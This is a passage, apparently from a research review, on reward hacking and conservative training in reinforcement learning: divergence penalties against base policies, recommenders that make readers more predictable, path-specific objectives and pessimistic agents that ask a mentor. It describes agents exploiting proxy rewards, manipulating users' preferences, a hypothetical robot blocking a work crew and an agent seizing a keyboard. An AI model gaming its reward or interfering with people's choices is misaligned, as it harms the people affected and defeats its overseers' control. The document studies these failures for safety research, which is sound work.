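The researchers chose the best weight in each case by looking at the true reward, which a designer wouldn't have. A bad weight can make the agent worse than the base policy. In the insulin simulator, the strongest penalty on states and actions gave a score of −113.3, compared with −72.6 for the base policy. In theory, that weight should have kept the agent at least as good as the base policy, but the guarantee assumes the divergence is known, and real training only has an estimate. The shortfall probably came from poor estimates of the divergence or imperfect training.

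The penalty on states alone is the closest to the familiarity rewards in the earlier sections, and it did poorly in traffic. The chi-squared version barely improved on the base policy. The Kullback–Leibler version had a good median, −1.34, but a standard deviation of 22.6, about what one collapsed run in five would produce. The penalty on states alone was also sensitive to its weight. At the chi-squared weight that worked best for states and actions, its score fell to −42.24. The bound applies to states alone only if neither reward depends on the action, which may explain the poor results. Liu and colleagues list acceleration among the terms of the traffic rewards, and a car's acceleration depends directly on what the driver does. In the pandemic simulator, however, the penalty on states alone did best.

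### Similar doses and very different patients

The penalty on actions failed in the insulin simulator. The proxy emphasises cost, so the agent had a reason to give slightly less insulin each time. Each dose stayed close to the base policy's, but the effects built up in the patient's blood, and typical glucose levels ended far outside the healthy range. A penalty that compares glucose levels captures this shift, which hardly affects a penalty that compares doses.

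Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for almost any penalty on differences in actions, there is a world where some policy improves its penalised score while doing worse than the base policy. In their example, an agent starts in a good state, or very occasionally in a bad one, and can never return once it has left the good state. Taking γ as 0.99, the base policy leaves with a probability of 1% per step and the new policy with a probability of 2%. This tiny change in the choice of action reduces the share of time spent in the good state from a half to about a third.

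Laidlaw and colleagues expect the choice between the two penalties to start mattering for language models too, as developers train them over long conversations or with tools. An agent that edits files could make a series of edits that each look ordinary but together leave the project in a state no trusted agent would have produced.

### When no weight works

A useful penalty has to be strong enough to make cheating unattractive and weak enough to let the agent improve. Suppose the reference is a cautious policy with an observed return of 10. The intended policy has a return of 12 and is at a distance of 1 from the reference, while a cheating policy has a return of 20 and is at a distance of 3. With a penalty of λ times the distance, the intended policy beats the cautious one if 12 − λ > 10, so λ must be below 2. It beats the cheating policy if 12 − λ > 20 − 3λ, so λ must be above 4, and no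 weight meets both conditions. If the cheating policy were at a distance of 6, any weight between 1.6 and 2 would work.

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, checked how often a suitable weight exists in four gridworlds. They trained the cautious policy in a version of each world with no way to cheat, the cheating policy on the observed reward, and the intended policy on the true reward. They then estimated each policy's return and its distance from the cautious one. Each policy either chose actions with higher estimated values more often, or took a random action 5% of the time and otherwise the one with the highest estimated value. The table gives the percentage of ten training runs in which some weight ranked the intended policy above the other two.

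| Choice of actions | Divergence | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By value | √χ² | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| By value | Kullback–Leibler | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Mostly the best | √χ² | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| Mostly the best | Kullback–Leibler | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

No penalty weight worked in Rocks and Diamonds, where the agent earns 1 for each diamond and loses 1 for each rock. A switch raises the observed reward for a rock to 10, although the designer still wants diamonds. The agent could gain so much by cheating that a penalty large enough to deter it would also have cancelled the benefit of collecting diamonds better.

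The test ranks three fixed policies and doesn't train an agent with the penalty. Training could find a fourth policy that improves on the cautious one without cheating, or one that cheats less conspicuously. A penalty weight that works for one run may fail for the next. The result doesn't contradict the bound, because a strong enough penalty would still keep the agent at the cautious policy, though often it would also keep the agent from improving on that policy.

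The two papers report opposite results in tomato-watering worlds, and their base policies may explain much of the difference. Laidlaw and colleagues trained their base policy on the true reward and then made 10% of its actions random, so the agent could improve a lot by making fewer mistakes. The cautious policy in the feasibility test learned in a world without the misleading bucket, and it may have been much further from the intended policy.

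Opryshko and colleagues propose a different safeguard, so their comparison tested a rival to their own method. For each surprising new experience, their agent simulates two short training runs, one with the experience and one without it. It scores the two resulting policies by its current value estimates and discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score. In all four gridworlds, this worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. But this method also depends on trusted data. The agent first needs examples free of cheating, and when it had none, it hacked the reward just as an ordinary agent does.

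### Matching a distribution and maximising familiarity

The penalty in these experiments rewards an agent for matching the reference distribution, like the divergence penalty that sent the warehouse robot from its charger back to the aisles. The difference from log p(s) also matters for events that an agent doesn't normally control. Suppose 90% of the days in a reference are dry and 10% are rainy, and an agent can control the weather. The reward log p(s) is −0.11 for a dry day and −2.30 for a rainy one. The agent averages −0.33 per day if it leaves the weather alone and −0.11 if it prevents rain, so it prefers to prevent rain even though rain is a normal part of the reference.

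With a chi-squared penalty, the agent that leaves the weather alone has a divergence of 0, and the one that prevents all rain has a divergence of 0.11, so the matching agent keeps the rain. The adjusted reward in the training method has the same effect at each step, because it depends on how often the agent visits a state compared with the base policy. As long as it rains on 10% of days under both policies, a rainy day carries no extra penalty. If the agent starts to prevent rain, dry days become too common and lose reward, while rainy days gain it.

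The traffic and insulin results are therefore much stronger evidence for matching than for the simpler reward log p(s), which Laidlaw and colleagues didn't test.

Matching has its own side incentives. If the state records only whether it is raining, the agent could make all the rain fall at harvest time without any penalty, because the overall share would still be 10%. If the climate became wetter or drier for reasons unrelated to the agent, the agent would have a reason to bring the share of rain back to 10%. Restoring the reference conditions is a form of interference if other people have chosen the new ones.

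### Frozen and re-sampled references

Whether matching leads to interference depends on where the reference comes from. A log of past behaviour doesn't change with the environment, but Laidlaw and colleagues run the trusted policy again in every round of training, so their reference shows what it would encounter in the current environment. Suppose the climate shifts on its own, and 30% of days are now rainy. The trusted policy doesn't affect the weather, so its new runs also contain 30% rainy days. The table gives the chi-squared divergence for an agent that accepts the change and for one that reverses it.

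| Reference | Agent leaves rain at 30% | Agent cuts rain to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen, 10% rain | 0.44 | 0 |
| Re-sampled, 30% rain | 0 | 0.19 |

Undoing the change reduces the agent's penalty under the frozen reference but creates a penalty under the re-sampled one. The same holds for the warehouse. If the manager installs new shelving and the trusted policy drives around it, the new layout appears throughout the trusted policy's runs, so an agent that blocked the work crew would be in unfamiliar conditions. Re-sampling works much like the inaction baselines in the gridworlds, except that the baseline is competent behaviour instead of doing nothing.

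This follows from the mathematics, but nobody has measured it. The simulators stayed the same throughout training, and the method re-runs the base policy only to estimate the divergence. A single set of runs would work as well in a world that doesn't change. Liu and colleagues collect the reference runs once, before training starts, in the outline of their algorithm. A developer who did this to save computing time would replace the re-sampled reference with a frozen one and lose the protection against interference.

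Re-sampling also requires a world that the agent hasn't altered. A simulator can start each run afresh, but in a real warehouse, an aisle that the agent blocked in the morning would still be blocked during the trusted policy's runs that afternoon. The trusted policy must also cope with changes such as the new shelving. A policy copied from six months of logs might crash into it, and the reference would then include those crashes. Finally, the reference stops updating when training ends, so if the agent keeps acting for years afterwards, somebody would need to keep re-running the trusted policy and retraining the agent against it.

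### What the guarantee needs

The bound measures improvement over the base policy, so its usefulness depends on how good that policy is. If the base policy neglects patients, the bound guarantees only that the new policy won't neglect them much more. Laidlaw and colleagues used fairly good base policies. Their traffic policy copied a standard model of human driving, their insulin policy copied a controller that the simulator's designers had tuned, and their pandemic policy was based partly on real governments' strategies.

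Weaker reference policies produce the same dilemma as the feasibility test. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) trained reference policies for traffic and insulin on only a few demonstrations, and one for the tomato world on a layout with fewer tomatoes. A strong penalty then keeps the agent near a mediocre policy, while a weak one lets it exploit the proxy. Replacing the reference with the agent's latest policy after each round didn't help much.

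The researchers had more success correcting the proxy itself. Their method trains an agent on the proxy, collects judgements of whether the agent's behaviour or the reference policy's is better, and uses them to learn a correction to add to the proxy. Then it repeats the process with the corrected reward. This outperformed training with a penalty, even though the researchers had used the true reward to pick the best penalty. It works even with a randomly initialised reference policy, because the agent is only compared with the reference and doesn't have to stay near it. The method needs a lot of feedback, from 361 comparisons per round in traffic to 6,241 in the pandemic simulator. The researchers generated these from the true reward, and real experts would be slower and less consistent. In the insulin simulator, the corrected reward also stopped working well when they trained a new agent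 on it for much longer.

The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour, and the strength of that correlation, r, limits the gain the bound can guarantee. For the first bound, the largest guaranteed gain is half of √χ² when r is 0.8 and about 0.15 of √χ² when r is 0.3. If people have scored enough of the base policy's behaviour, a designer can get a correlated proxy by fitting a reward to their scores. If the fitted reward's average squared error is at most 20% of the true reward's variance, r is at least 0.8. Without enough scores, the designer has to guess r. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result, but they acknowledge that there is no principled way to select it.

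Both bounds also require that the new policy only take actions in a state that the base policy sometimes takes there. If it takes any others, the proxy and the true reward can differ by any amount for those actions, and the true divergence is infinite. In practice the penalty is finite because it comes from the discriminator, and Laidlaw and colleagues cap its contribution to the reward to keep training stable. Liu and colleagues found that the original method trained the discriminator too little, and that its policies still visited some state-action pairs the base policy had never visited. Training the discriminator for longer reduced these visits substantially. They detected none in the pandemic and insulin simulators, but warn that the discriminator may have missed rare events outside the base policy's experience. A more capable agent would probably find more of these state-action pairs,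 and neither bound limits what it could do there.

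## Recommenders and energy pricing, where the environment is people

A news recommender scores well when it correctly predicts which articles readers will click on. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, point out that it can raise its score either by predicting readers better or by making them easier to predict. In the earlier experiments, agents made their surroundings steadier by catching butterflies or clearing lines in Tetris. A recommender's surroundings are people, so making them steadier means changing what they like or which of them keep using it.

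A click predictor usually learns by minimising the surprise of each click. Average surprise is the entropy of the reader's clicks plus the divergence between those clicks and the predictions, so it falls when the predictions improve or when the reader's tastes narrow. Even for a perfect predictor, average surprise is 0.69 nats per click if a reader splits clicks evenly between sport and politics, but only 0.20 if the reader picks sport 95% of the time.

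Krueger and colleagues call the second route auto-induced distributional shift, a change in an algorithm's inputs caused by its own behaviour. Snow changes the inputs to a crash predictor trained in summer, but this doesn't count because the predictor didn't cause it. A collision alarm causes such a shift when it makes drivers brake, as intended. In news recommendation, they consider the shift a form of cheating. It can change who uses the site, as when inflammatory articles drive moderate readers away, or what the remaining readers want.

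### Incentives that a learner may never find

An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the learner's score. A present incentive is revealed if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would learn the behaviour at above-chance rates, and hidden otherwise. The learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

If some readers are harder to predict than others, the recommender has an incentive to drive them away. A recommender that learns only from the current click gets no feedback on who comes back, so this incentive stays hidden. A training process that compares whole recommenders over several weeks can reveal it. Even then, the recommender may not act on it, because working out which articles drive people away may be too difficult.

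This makes it hard to tell a hidden incentive from one that a learner was too weak to pursue. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two "unit tests" so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive it can detect.

In the supervised test, the learner predicts two random numbers, A and B, both with an average of 0. The best prediction for each is 0, but if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for B, the variance of A drops to zero on the next step. If both variances are otherwise 1, a learner that always predicts 0 has a total expected squared error of 2 per step. A learner that always predicts just over 0.5 for B has an error of about 1.25 on B and none on A, so its total error is lower even though its prediction for B is worse. Ordinary gradient descent reduces only the current error, so it pulls the prediction for B back towards 0.

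The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. Constant cooperation earns 0 per step, compared with −0.5 for constant defection. But with the discount factor γ set to 0, the learner is supposed to optimise only the current reward, so it should defect. Despite its name, cooperation counts as a failure here because it means the learner is giving up current reward to influence its own future inputs.

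### How population-based training exposed the incentive

The ordinary learners passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals it replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. The rewards and errors stayed the same, and each learner still optimised only the current step. With large populations, many learners failed. In the dilemma, failures were more common when the intervals were short, because there were more rounds of selection.

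Part of the explanation is that selection works over a longer period than the learners do. A learner that happens to cooperate improves its own later conditions, which makes it more likely to survive. But the failures also occurred when the interval between rounds of selection was a single step. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so its latest reward is probably 0, while a steady defector's is −0.5. Selection based only on the latest reward therefore still favours cooperators.

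Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, can make the same mistake without any population. Its policy usually repeats itself, so defection mostly follows defection and cooperation mostly follows cooperation, and the learner can end up estimating similar values for the two actions. In 10 of 30 runs, it cooperated most of the time. Krueger and colleagues got this result only by choosing particular starting conditions, without which the learner always defected.

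The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so another learner benefits from its investments. This reduced failures to near the ordinary level in both tests and stopped Q-learning from settling on cooperation. It was less reliable with ten learners and an interval of one step, where cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time.

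Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Readers always become more interested in the type of article at the top of the page, and they visit more often if they like what they see. Some drift is therefore built in, and the researchers tested whether population-based training would increase it. Over 20 trials, it made recommenders more accurate sooner, but readers' interests also changed faster and further. The mix of readers changed faster too, and typically collapsed to a single type within a few hundred steps.

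Accuracy could explain some of the drift, so the researchers also compared recommenders at equal accuracy. Population-based training caused less drift than ordinary training below about 60% accuracy and more drift above it. A test on weak recommenders could therefore miss an incentive that stronger ones would act on.

Here, context swapping had little effect on drift under population-based training, and without that training it mainly slowed learning. The copies of the site attract different readers over time, so a recommender's task changes as it moves between them.

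A familiarity reward could go wrong in the same way. In the earlier shelf example, a robot trained to look one step ahead left the moved shelf alone. Suppose a company trains twenty such robots and, after each shift of 1,000 steps, copies those with the highest total familiarity. With the same figures, a robot that carries on working scores −3,000, and one that spends ten steps dragging the shelf back scores −1,040. If any robot does this by accident, selection will spread the habit, even though nobody has changed the reward or lengthened the robots' training horizon. An audit of the reward formula and the discount factor would find no change, so it would also have to cover how the company chooses which robots to copy.

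### Steady demand in a simulated office

*Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (Arnold, Srivastava and colleagues, 2021) applies *SMiRL*, a method developed for games and robots, to setting electricity prices for office workers. Solar and wind power vary, so grids benefit when customers move their use to hours when energy is plentiful. In each one-day step of the simulation, the controller receives the grid's hourly prices and sets its own for the workers, who shift their use to cheaper hours.

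The controller's main reward rises as the logarithm of the energy bill falls. Arnold and colleagues added a familiarity reward with a weight of 0.12:

−Σ [ log σᵢ + (sᵢ − μᵢ)² / (2σᵢ²) ]

Here sᵢ is consumption in hour i, and μᵢ and σᵢ are the average and standard deviation of past consumption in that hour. The controller's reward is higher when today's consumption is close to the past average and when past consumption varied less.

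The controller with the familiarity reward converged after roughly 50,000 steps instead of 110,000 and ended with the same energy reward. Demand was also steadier from day to day throughout. When the familiarity reward had a weight of 0.25 or more, the controller settled on worse prices than one without it. At a weight of 0.01, it made no noticeable difference.

Arnold and colleagues wanted steady demand. They describe the aim as "adjusting people's habits in a stable system", so that workers wouldn't have to make sense of an unstable one. Wanting stable prices is reasonable, but the reward measures how steady people's behavior is, so the controller gets the same reward whether its prices hold people to a routine or they choose it.

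Suppose the office introduces flexible hours. Energy use in one evening hour has averaged 2 units with a standard deviation of 0.5, and it rises to 4. The familiarity reward for that hour falls by 8 on the first day, or 0.96 after weighting. Because the main reward is based on the logarithm of the bill, the controller would gain that day by pushing workers back to their old hours, even if this multiplied the bill by 2.5. This pressure fades as new evenings enter the record and shift the reference, though slowly if the controller has years of data.

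The formula implies this side incentive, but the experiment didn't test it. The simulated workers respond to prices, and none of them has a new baby or changes shifts. The simulation did show another way that steadiness can raise the controller's reward without benefiting people. Both controllers cleared demand from the expensive peak hours, and the one with the familiarity reward did so sooner, but demand piled up just before the peak. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that such spikes would be bad for the grid if many offices had them. They attribute the spikes to the incomplete simulation, which doesn't charge for them, and expect a better reward to spread demand out.

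### Leaving preferences alone without freezing them

In a footnote, Krueger and colleagues reject the idea of rewarding a system for keeping people as they are so that it won't change them. They distinguish having no incentive to change someone's preferences from having an incentive to preserve them. They often prefer the former because people also change their minds for good reasons, such as a convincing argument. A recommender with an incentive to preserve its readers' politics would have a reason to hide that argument, which would be a form of interference.

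Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turn the distinction into a training method. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. A reader's political beliefs are an example. The designer draws a causal graph of how actions lead to reward, then removes the routes that pass through the delicate part. Write U for the return, a for an action and Z(a) for the delicate state that the action leads to. Ordinary training and the path-specific objective then differ in one place:

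ordinary: choose a to maximise U( a, Z(a) )

path-specific: choose a to maximise U( a, Z(ā) )

Whatever the agent does, its score is calculated as if the delicate state had developed under the default action ā, which might come from a trusted policy. The agent therefore can't gain by changing that state or by holding it still.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short way, and the agent can push the person into a river. An ordinary agent does so and takes the short way. If the person's position is treated as delicate, the agent's score for the short way is calculated as if the person were still there, so pushing gains nothing and the agent goes the long way. If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short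 way. An agent with a familiarity reward, trained on scenes with someone on the path, might also leave the person alone, but it would have a reason to stop the person from going home.

The researchers also reran Krueger and colleagues' news simulation with readers' interests as the delicate state. They tried three estimates of how interests would develop by default: a simulation with random recommendations, a simple rule, and interests frozen at their starting values. Over 100 runs, all three reduced the drift in interests by similar amounts, with little loss of accuracy and less than 15% extra training time. Reader loyalty drifted as much as before, which the researchers intended because they had decided that a site may win loyalty by giving good service. Context swapping slowed the drift at first but increased it in the end.

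Interests still drifted under the path-specific objective, and even random recommendations changed them, because the simulated readers come to like whatever they see. The method removes the incentive to influence readers but doesn't prevent influence as a side effect, so it is safe only if the delicate state is "stable", meaning that incidental influence rarely does harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people already withstand pressure from many directions, but say that stability is hard to prove.

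The method also requires someone to draw the causal graph and find a way to observe things like beliefs. Beyond a single time step, experiments can't identify the effects that the objective needs, so designers have to rely on a simulator or on further assumptions. Choosing what counts as delicate is an ethical decision, and it can be an awkward one, as in the office example. The controller's job there is to change when people use electricity, so declaring all consumption delicate would remove the only way prices can lower the bill. The designer would have to separate today's response to a price from a lasting habit, but both look the same in the meter data.

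A different proposal, "bounded influence" from *Constructive Alignment* (2026), limits how much a system can change a person's preferences. It compares the person's expected preferences under the system with those under a baseline policy, then caps the size of each shift and the total over a period. Changes that would have happened under the baseline don't count against the system. The incentive to influence people remains, so a recommender could still benefit from making them more predictable within the caps.

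### Are people becoming more predictable?

The computer scientist Stuart Russell argued in *Human Compatible* that social media algorithms which maximise clicks do so by making users' preferences more predictable. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021) called this "a pretty bold and surprising claim" and asked what supported it. Much more data is available now, but most of it doesn't measure whether the algorithms make preferences more predictable.

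The evidence from simulations is ambiguous. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) used real Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening records to simulate two years of choices with eight kinds of recommender, each retrained monthly. Each person's consumption became less varied over time at every level of reliance on recommendations, including zero, so the recommender can't be the whole cause. The simulated people draw 40% of the options for their independent choices from what they have most often chosen before, which could produce narrowing on its own. On the Amazon data, recommenders also made people more alike. With three of the eight, the overlap between users more than doubled between no reliance and full reliance. On Last.fm, it rose by at most about 15%.

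In the largest field experiment, by contrast, improving the recommender made viewing more varied. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) studied 8.56 million Netflix subscribers for 60 days in early 2025. One group kept a frozen recommender and the other received every improvement. Subscribers in the improved group watched 1.2% more distinct titles, and a standard measure of how far viewing concentrates on a few titles fell by 1.2%. The share of sessions that began with a recommended title rose by 0.5%. The researchers all worked for Netflix. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from largely the same team, used a model of viewers' choices to estimate that going back to older algorithms would make viewing less varied.

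Viewers can watch a wider variety of titles and still become more predictable, since they can take each title from the top of the page. The rise in recommended viewing fits both of the routes that Krueger and colleagues describe. Netflix may have predicted its subscribers better, or the subscribers may have become easier to predict. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by applying the same frozen predictor to both groups. If it did better on the people who had used the newer recommender, they would have become more predictable.

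Other field experiments show that feeds can change people and that people's responses change feeds. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching the algorithm on moved political opinions in a conservative direction, but switching it off had no comparable effect. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a short-video platform that showed celebrities telling users to go to bed. Late-night use rose by 14.75% and remained higher for weeks after the campaign. Their explanation describes a feedback loop in which the campaign revealed an existing taste for celebrity videos, and the recommender learned to serve those videos but didn't create the taste for them.

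Since AI assistants arrived, some kinds of output have clearly become easier to predict. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, examined 61,565 programs submitted to contests on the data-science site Kaggle. Programs often set a "seed", an arbitrary number that makes random results repeatable. When ChatGPT came out, about 42% of the programs that set a seed used the number 42. By May 2026, 91.9% did. The wording of the code also became more alike, but the approaches to the problems didn't. The data are observational, so they can't establish that AI assistants caused the change, but programs with more signs of AI-written comments were also more likely to use 42. Burtch suggests that people converge on the choices they leave to the assistant. Such convergence doesn't require a reward for predictability.

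Experiments on writing find similar effects over short periods. *Technohybridism* (2026) cites one in which predictive text led people to write shorter and more predictable image captions, and notes that such studies usually cover single sessions or limited samples. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports randomised trials in which help from a language model made people's writing more alike and influenced the views they expressed.

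None of these studies shows an assistant learning to make its users predictable because this raises its score, but a related incentive may exist. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude and found that users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them. A developer who trains on approval could unintentionally reinforce potentially disempowering behaviour.

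Selection between finished models could reveal such an incentive, much as population-based training did. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an invented example with two email-writing assistants. Both produce a usable draft for 90% of routine requests, but on difficult requests the weaker assistant succeeds 30% of the time and the stronger one 70%. The stronger assistant also writes many more excellent routine emails, which encourages users to bring it something difficult next. The weaker assistant's users mostly stay with routine requests, so its success rate over two rounds is 86.7%, compared with 81.1% for the stronger one. A company that tested both on live users and kept the one with the higher success rate would choose the weaker assistant, which scores higher because it leads users to make fewer difficult requests.

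## Agents that ask a mentor or choose familiar plans when the situation is new

A warehouse robot that meets a new shelving layout could stop and ask the foreman where to drive. In such designs, unfamiliarity affects how the agent chooses, or who chooses for it, but the agent gets no extra reward for being in familiar states. It therefore seems to have nothing to gain from keeping readers predictable or shelves in their old places, though that depends on how it values the unfamiliar futures it could prevent.

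### A pessimist with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an idealised agent that assumes the worst about whatever it hasn't yet learned. The agent holds a large collection of world-models, each of which predicts observations and rewards from the history so far. It gives every model a weight and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. A human or a trusted program serves as its mentor. Each step goes as follows:

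1. Rank the world-models by weight and keep the top ones until their combined weight exceeds a set level β, such as 0.95.
2. For every policy, work out the expected future reward in each model kept. The lowest figure is the policy's pessimistic value.
3. Pick the policy with the highest pessimistic value.
4. Draw one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their weights, and work out what that mentor would earn in that world.
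5. Let the mentor act if this figure beats the pessimistic value by more than a random positive margin, or if every policy's pessimistic value is zero. Otherwise, follow the policy from step 3.

Suppose the warehouse robot can reach the packing station by a dry aisle it knows or by a shorter one that has flooded. It has two world-models, and the table gives the value of each route on a scale from 0 to 1.

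| World-model | Weight | Dry aisle | Flooded aisle |
|---|---|---|---|
| The water is harmless | 0.97 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Driving into the water ends all reward | 0.03 | 0.5 | 0 |

An agent that maximises average reward compares 0.5 for the dry aisle with 0.97 × 0.7, or about 0.68, for the flooded one, and drives into the water. A pessimist with β at 0.95 does the same, because the first model's weight of 0.97 is enough on its own. With β at 0.99, the pessimist has to keep both models. The flooded aisle's worst case is then 0, so the robot prefers the dry one.

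The robot may still ask the mentor. Suppose it expects the mentor to drive through the water, and the random margin is spread evenly between 0 and 2. The robot draws the first model 97% of the time. The mentor's 0.7 is then 0.2 higher than 0.5, and that difference exceeds the margin one time in ten, so the robot asks on about 9.7% of such steps. If the mentor drives through and rewards continue, the robot can rule out the second model and use the aisle itself from then on.

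Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the agent's policy eventually becomes worth at least as much as the mentor's, and the chance of asking falls towards zero. The agent can also do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor picks heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads gives a reward of 1 while tails gives ½. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. The proofs don't establish how long any of this takes.

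### The theorem on unprecedented events

The main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. An event E here is a set of histories that each end with an action, such as all those in which the robot has just driven into water. The theorem gives a lower bound on the probability that the agent never makes E happen for the first time, except on a step where the mentor chose the action:

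1 − (1 − β) / (c w)

Here w is the agent's initial weight on the true world-model. The proof uses a second model that matches the true one until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever, and c is that model's initial weight as a fraction of w. Because the two models make the same predictions until E happens, no evidence before then can change the ratio of their weights. If β is high enough, the agent always keeps the second model, so any policy that would immediately cause E has a pessimistic value of zero. The agent then picks another policy or, if every policy scores zero, asks the mentor.

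The theorem's main attraction is that nobody has to define the bad event in advance. It assumes that the agent's models include both the true world and the zero-reward version for E. Cohen and Hutter meet the second condition by including every model within some limit on computing time and memory, so the theorem covers events that a program within a related limit can recognise. The theorem doesn't assume that the mentor is safe, and the mentor may cause E.

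The required level of pessimism can be extreme. Suppose w is 0.01, and each extra bit of program halves a model's initial weight. If E takes ten bits to describe, c is about 0.001. β must then be about 0.9999999 to keep the chance of failure below 1%. Cohen and Hutter point out that the mentor could act alone for a while first, which would raise the weight of the true model. If that weight rose to 0.5, a β of 0.999995 would be enough.

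michaelcohen (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, the forum post that introduced the work, says that a more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it starts acting. It leaves open how useful the agent would be at a level of pessimism that people could trust. The post also covers delayed harm. "Taking an action that will probably cause E later" counts as an event too, but it may be too complex for the theorem to cover. In a comment below the post, Rohin Shah compares the approach with impact measures and doubts that a method with no information about human values can both rule out every catastrophe and remain useful.

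The agent would take far too much computation to run. michaelcohen suggests approximating the worst case with an adversary that searches for a simple world-model that fits past observations but predicts a bad outcome for the agent's plan.

### Causing change and preventing it

A corollary of the theorem shows that, with the same high probability, causing an unprecedented event within the complexity limit is never useful to the agent. A sufficiently pessimistic robot therefore has no reason to rearrange the warehouse in a way nobody has before, provided the rearrangement is within that limit.

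However, the zero-reward model predicts the same loss no matter who causes the event. Suppose the event is new shelving appearing in the camera image. If the robot can't stop the work crew, every policy's pessimistic value drops to zero when the shelving appears, and the robot cautiously asks its mentor what to do, as people want. If the robot can stop the crew, it could prefer to do so, because its worst case for letting them finish is that all reward ends, while its worst case for stopping them may be much better.

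The danger is greatest when a familiar action can prevent an unfamiliar outcome. Barricading the door would itself be unprecedented, so a pessimistic enough robot also has a model in which doing so ends all reward at once. Waiting earns at least some reward until the crew finishes, so the robot waits. But robots have parked across aisles many times without harm. "Parking there while a crew is waiting" may still be unprecedented, but it takes longer to describe, so the robot gives less weight to the model that predicts disaster from it and may not keep that model at all.

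The rule for asking doesn't solve this problem. The agent asks only when it expects the mentor to earn more than its own pessimistic estimate of what it would earn itself. If the new layout would be just as productive as the old one, and blocking the crew secures the old level of reward, the mentor's expected reward never exceeds the robot's estimate by the required margin, so the robot could block the crew without asking anyone.

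Cohen and Hutter don't discuss prevention. The argument above follows from their definition of the agent, but it's only an example and doesn't establish how often a pessimist would interfere. Their paper also contains an informal argument that suggests a pessimist would avoid interfering. An agent might have one model in which reward depends on the keys pressed on a certain computer, and another in which it depends on how satisfied the operators are. An ordinary agent might seize the keyboard to find out which is right. A pessimist that keeps both models expects little reward from this, because in the second model it would displease the operators. For the same reason, it would expect little reward from blocking a crew that the operators had hired. The argument works only if the agent keeps a model based on satisfaction, and Cohen and Hutter say that they haven't settled the matter.

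The pessimistic agent also has less reason to undo a change than an agent with a fixed familiarity reward. Cohen and Hutter assume that real rewards never fall to zero. Once the shelving is up and rewards keep arriving, the pessimistic agent drops the model that wrongly predicted they would end, whereas the reference point for a fixed familiarity reward never changes.

### Plans that resemble approved ones

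Alignment researchers have also proposed a less mathematical kind of caution, in which an agent learns narrow concepts and pursues its goals by ordinary means. Suppose someone gives 3, 5, 13 and 19 as examples of a concept. "All odd numbers" is a simple rule that fits, but it also includes −1 and numbers in the billions. "Odd numbers from 3 to 19" is simple and conservative. A list of the four numbers is even more conservative, but it isn't simple and excludes every new example. An agent asked to make a burrito similarly needs a concept narrow enough to exclude poisoned burritos, even if it has never seen one, but wide enough to include a burrito that nobody has made before.

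Conservative planning applies the same idea to methods. An agent asked for a burrito would buy ingredients and cook them rather than invent a machine that assembles burritos from molecules. It can look for a plan with few unusual steps, or make the best plan it can and flag the unusual steps for a person to check. The second option rules out fewer good plans, because the person can approve a new method that is better.

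A familiar method doesn't make a bad goal safe. If an agent's goal is to make people smile, a conservative plan might be to give them heroin, since existing drugs already produce smiles. A powerful optimiser could also find a dangerous case that is still inside the conservative boundary.

Conservative planning doesn't reward the robot for having the shelves in their old places, so it avoids the most direct side incentive. But a similar incentive can return over a long horizon, because a planner that tries to minimise unusual steps over the next year would do better if the building never changed. A check that flags only unusual steps would also miss approved steps that obstruct people, such as closing an aisle.

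One proposal for brain-like AI assumes the system would build each plan from smaller pieces, each with its own learned prediction of reward. If the predictions for a plan's pieces are 8, 3 and −5, their average is 2 and the plan looks good. The conservative rule uses the minimum, −5, so one bad piece can be enough to reject the whole plan. The system could also pause when the predictions conflict strongly and let people resolve the conflict. Someone has to set the threshold for pausing, and a bad setting would either paralyse the system or let it miss important conflicts.

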